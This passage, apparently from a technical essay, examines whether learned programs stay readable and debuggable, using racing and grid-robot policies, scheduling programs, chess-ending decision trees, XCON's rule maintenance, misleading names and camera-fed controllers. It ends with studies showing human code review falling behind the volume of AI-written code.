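The method finds no program for models that work on short inputs but break on long ones, which are exactly the models that need debugging. When Huang and colleagues looked for programs that matched such models only on the shorter inputs, they could decompile some of the models but not others. Even these programs could not explain the failures, because they did not match the models' behaviour on the longer inputs where the failures occurred.

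## Does readability survive on larger tasks?

Many of the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from transformers were only a few lines long, but they performed simple tasks such as counting letters. Harder tasks may need longer programs, inputs without names, or neural networks to interpret images, all of which make code harder to read. Designers can keep a program short by accepting worse results.

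### Does readable code perform worse?

Some researchers have claimed that programmatic policies generalize better than neural networks to situations outside their training. In a standard example, racing programs from Verma and colleagues completed laps on tracks they had never trained on, where the faster neural networks crashed.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, researchers suspected that the programs generalised because they drove slowly. They retrained the networks with a more cautious reward. With its terms rearranged, the reward at each moment is

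V × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|).

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. The original networks used β = 1 and the cautious ones β = 0.5. When the car points straight along the track, the bracket is β − |d|. If d is 0.6, each extra unit of speed adds 0.4 to the original reward but subtracts 0.1 from the cautious one. The cautious reward therefore favours slowing down when the car strays this far from the middle.

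| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | all 4 |

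Networks could generalise after all, and on the last two tracks they were also faster than the program. Most networks never learned to complete the training track, but an engineer would notice this and discard the ones that failed. The researchers suspect that the programs would also have crashed on new tracks if the search had been better at finding fast programs.

The researchers got a similar result in Karel, a language for controlling a robot on a grid. Agents trained on grids of up to 12 by 12 squares and were tested on grids of 100 by 100. In earlier work, one kind of network had seen the whole grid, while the programs could check only the squares around the robot. This time, they gave a simple network the same local checks as the programs, along with the robot's last action, which it needs because a staircase can look the same on the way up and on the way down. On the large grids,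 this network got a perfect score on four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs.

This change should also make the network easier to inspect. Karel has four independent yes/no checks and five actions, so the network can receive only about 80 different inputs. An engineer could print its entire policy as a table.

Neither approach worked well when a car had to leave a parking space tighter than those in training. The networks succeeded in 86% of training cases but only 18% of test cases, while the programs succeeded in 26% and 16%. Two of the 30 programs solved every test case, and none of the 15 networks did.

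To show where programs might have an advantage, the researchers designed a maze with so few walls that an agent can't get through by following one and has to remember where it has been. A program search that used a language model to write Python found breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores squares in order of distance. This method solved every test maze, while a network with memory averaged about 0.1 out of 1. But the program search was run only once, and the comparison was uneven because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

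Coding agents have since produced stronger results. Codex, for example, beat model-free reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks. The racing and Karel experiments give good reason to ask how carefully the losing networks were trained.

#### Factory schedules and chess

Hu and colleagues compared their scheduling programs with neural methods by measuring how much longer each schedule took than the best one known. For 15 jobs on 15 machines, the programs' schedules took 9.1% longer on average, compared with 17.0% for a neural network that chose among the same five rules of thumb. The programs beat this network on all 16 groups of problems. Neural methods that build or improve whole schedules directly did better, and the best of them beat the programs on 13 of the 16 groups. Some of these methods need much more computation for each new problem.

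Hu and colleagues also trained a separate program for every problem, so their results don't show that one program can handle new ones. A factory planner would have another program to read for each new problem.

They allowed at most four levels of if-statement because people find large programs hard to understand. They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the gap between the best program and the best possible policy is at most a constant times c^d, where d is the number of levels and c is a number between 0 and 1. If c is 0.7, going from four levels to eight cuts this limit from 24% of the constant to about 6%, but the largest possible program grows from 15 conditions to 255 and from 90 weights to 1,530. The proof considers only policies that choose among the five rules of thumb, so the limit excludes any performance lost by relying on those rules.

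Making programs readable seems to sacrifice much more performance in full games of chess. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* describes a system that learned tactics as Prolog rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. Prolog is well suited to this because tactics such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, take only a few lines to define. The aim was to imitate beginners, not to win, but the only reported success was that the rules imitated them better than random moves did.

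These results don't support a general claim that programs can be made readable without losing performance. Readable programs do well when people can supply a few informative inputs and useful actions, but those inputs and actions can improve a network too.

### Chess trees that experts could not follow

Learned programs for chess endings can be perfectly accurate and still unreadable. Michie (1982) describes tests of ID3, a system that learns decision trees, on endings with a king and rook against a king and knight. The trees, which ran as Pascal code, recognised patterns that chess masters see easily but that were effectively impossible to program by hand. Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, repeats Michie's later verdict that a tree ID3 had learned for a chess ending was completely correct but "just a total blackout" for human experts.

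Alen Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, looked for a way to learn decision trees that people could understand. (This is not the Ehud Shapiro who developed algorithmic debugging.) The task was to decide whether White can win with a king and a pawn one square from becoming a queen, against a king and rook. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move. When ID3 could use all 36 available tests at once, it produced trees that were right on every position, but they averaged 96 nodes and people could not follow them.

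In the alternative, called structured induction, people who understand the problem divide it into smaller questions, and ID3 learns a separate tree for each. This ending took nine trees. With the names written out, the top one is:

```
if can_capture_rook_safely:            won
elif simple_delay_to_queening:         not won   # from another tree
elif black_controls_queening_square:   not won
elif white_is_stalemated:              not won
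elif good_delayed_skewer_threat:       not won   # from another tree
else:                                  won
```

A skewer attacks a king, forcing it to move and expose the piece behind it. A chess player can read these lines first and open the other trees only if they matter.

According to Gaines, the nine trees have 122 nodes in total. The readable version therefore has more nodes than the unreadable ones, so its clarity can't come from being smaller. Gaines also says that the nine trees become incomprehensible again when combined into one. Alen Shapiro concluded that people can handle a tree of about seven tests if it forms a single chain, as the top tree does. This limit resembles the later idea of a cognitive window, but it came from work with a few experts, not from an experiment on readers.

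The project also left an unusually clear record of people debugging a learned program. After four weeks of work, the program was wrong on 1,918 positions. Six more weeks of work, with extra examples from the chess master Danny Kopec, reduced that to 15. A complete table of correct answers then became available and identified the remaining errors. The program could also print the reasons for each answer in English, and people used these to correct all 15 errors in less than two hours.

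Much of this success depended on a person dividing the problem into parts. The structured version needed only 61 examples. When ID3 learned one big tree from the same 61, it was right on 72% of positions, compared with 62% for always answering "won". The method therefore requires someone who understands the task well enough to divide it up, much as the racing programs required a sketch.

#### Shorter code with the same answers

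Rewriting a program more compactly can also make it easier to read. Gaines starts with 15 learned rules that decide whether a position in a rook-and-knight ending is safe or lost. Six of them list every combination of two alternatives with three others. If "safe" is the default answer, all 15 rules reduce to one condition, in which each distance is 1, 2 or 3:

```
lost = (in_line and rook_bears_on_king and rook_bears_on_knight
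        and (king_to_knight == 3 or knight_to_white_king == 1)
        and (king_to_rook >= 2 or rook_to_white_king == 1))
```

This gives the same answers in all 647 cases. Gaines also used a related method to learn the pawn ending directly, without dividing it into smaller questions, and judged the result about as simple as the structured version. But the method used the 36 tests that people had developed while dividing up the problem, and Alen Shapiro had seen little hope of finding adequate tests without that work.

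A learning system may also omit a test that readers expect. Gaines's directly learned program has no test for stalemate because its other tests happen to cover the same positions. Alen Shapiro noticed a similar problem with checkmate. In a position where White had already been checkmated, the program correctly answered that White was not winning, but it reached that answer because the white king was standing on the square where the pawn needed to go. A test suite that checked only the answers would never reveal this. Alen Shapiro suggested letting experts require certain tests in the tree, even when the examples don't need them.

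### Rules that keep changing

Code that is readable when it is new may not stay readable. XCON was a rule-based system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers. People wrote its rules, so it was not a learned program, but it shows how hard a large collection of rules can be to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of the rules changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so the company developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

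A team with a learned program could relearn its rules from new data instead of editing them, but might then have thousands of unfamiliar rules to read.

Library learning can shorten code by turning repeated fragments into functions, as DreamCoder does. If a fragment of eight operations appears five times, moving it into a function replaces 40 operations with 13, eight in the definition and five to call it. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* adds that reusing code may help a system learn new tasks from less experience. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that new scheduling programs could call earlier ones as if they were rules of thumb.

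The benefit to readers is less certain. In the experiment on family relations, a helper relation made one program much shorter but only slightly easier to understand. If a four-level scheduling program called several others of the same size, its top level would look short, but a planner would have to understand all of them to predict its decisions.

### Names that suggest too much

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope their code does. One example was a main loop called UNDERSTAND. He suggested renaming it G0034 and seeing whether anybody would still believe that the code understood something.

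Many learned programs use names like G0034. Names like `inv1` or `attn_0_0_outputs` won't mislead anyone, but readers have to work out what they mean. Language models can supply more helpful names, but these may be wrong, as GPT-4's `find_smallest_element` was.

In the program that Codex wrote for *StarCraft*, the variable `danger` has a misleading name. It is the distance to an enemy, so a soldier is safer when `danger` is high. Someone who relied on the name would think the test `danger < 2.8` makes soldiers retreat when there is little danger, and might wrongly reverse the comparison.

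People also choose ambiguous names. In the scheduling language, "available machine ratio" is clear enough, since it is 0.5 when five of ten machines are available. But a high "machine load balance" could mean that the load is even or that it is uneven. The example program gives this quantity a positive weight in its first condition, so a planner who guessed wrong would misread when the program favours "most work remaining".

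A name can also become inaccurate as the code behind it changes. The trees in Alen Shapiro's project look simple partly because they don't show the code behind each test, which can be as long as a screenful of C. For an easier chess ending, the developers often changed tests to fix single errors, and the tests became "cumbersome and internally opaque". The trees that used those tests would look the same after such a change.

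The students who read the family-relation programs did better with familiar names, but that experiment did not compare correct names with wrong ones, so it can't show how much harm a wrong name does.

Programmers can test some names the way they test code. If a function is called `find_largest`, a property-based test can run it on thousands of random lists and check that each answer is in the list and that no other item is larger. A name like `danger` is harder to test because somebody first has to decide what it should mean.

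### When the fault is in the network

A program that works from images usually needs a neural network to interpret them. Wang and colleagues describe two older ways to keep such programs readable. One allows only readable operations, but experts have to design these by hand and may leave out important information. The other represents what each network has learned by a set of typical examples, which doesn't always work. Their own method uses plain-English prompts, but the step from pixels to concepts is still unreadable. They point out that people can't fully explain their own vision either.

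Suppose the repaired cruise control gets the gap to the car in front from a network that looks at camera images. The car is moving at 14 metres per second and the gap is 24 metres. The car covers 28 metres in two seconds, so the two-second rule requires it to brake. But it is raining heavily, and the network estimates the gap at 41 metres. A debugger shows these steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
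| `gap = estimate_gap(image)` | 41 |
| `gap <= 30` | false |
| `speed <= 15` | true |
| Action | accelerate |

The last three steps are correct for a gap of 41 metres. The proof that the program obeys the two-second rule is still valid, but it applies to the estimated gap, not the real one. The fault is in the network that the first step calls.

Even so, the program makes the fault easier to locate. The estimate is in metres, so an engineer can compare it with a radar reading and see that the network is wrong. A single network that turned the image directly into an action might not produce a number to check.

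The engineer can also make the program tolerate small errors. If the network never overestimates the gap by more than 5 metres, raising the two gap thresholds from 30 and 60 to 35 and 65 guarantees that the car obeys the rule. But it is hard to prove that the errors never exceed 5 metres, because nobody can precisely describe every image that might show a car 24 metres away. Testing can only estimate how often larger errors occur. If the engineer tests 3,000 independent images and finds no such errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At ten images a second, that would allow about 36 bad estimates an hour.

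### More code than people can review

Coding agents usually write programs with descriptive names and a sensible structure, but they can produce more code than people have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. The code was mostly ordinary software, not learned policies, but reviewers face a similar task with both because they have to judge code that no person wrote.

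By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered about 84%, up from 19%.

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests roughly tripled. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, so they were still reviewing carefully but could not keep up. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

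This did not obviously harm the software. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers can undo a bad change only after somebody notices the problem. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code.

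*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for most of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%.

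Neither study tested whether reviewers understood what they approved. A reviewer may read a change closely without commenting, or comment after reading only part of it. He and colleagues summarise more direct evidence, which is mixed. Some research has found that AI-written code weakens developers' understanding of their own projects, but a controlled experiment found that code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to extend later. The ability to check and debug AI's code is concentrated among experienced developers, and other research has found that the extra code AI produces leaves more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.
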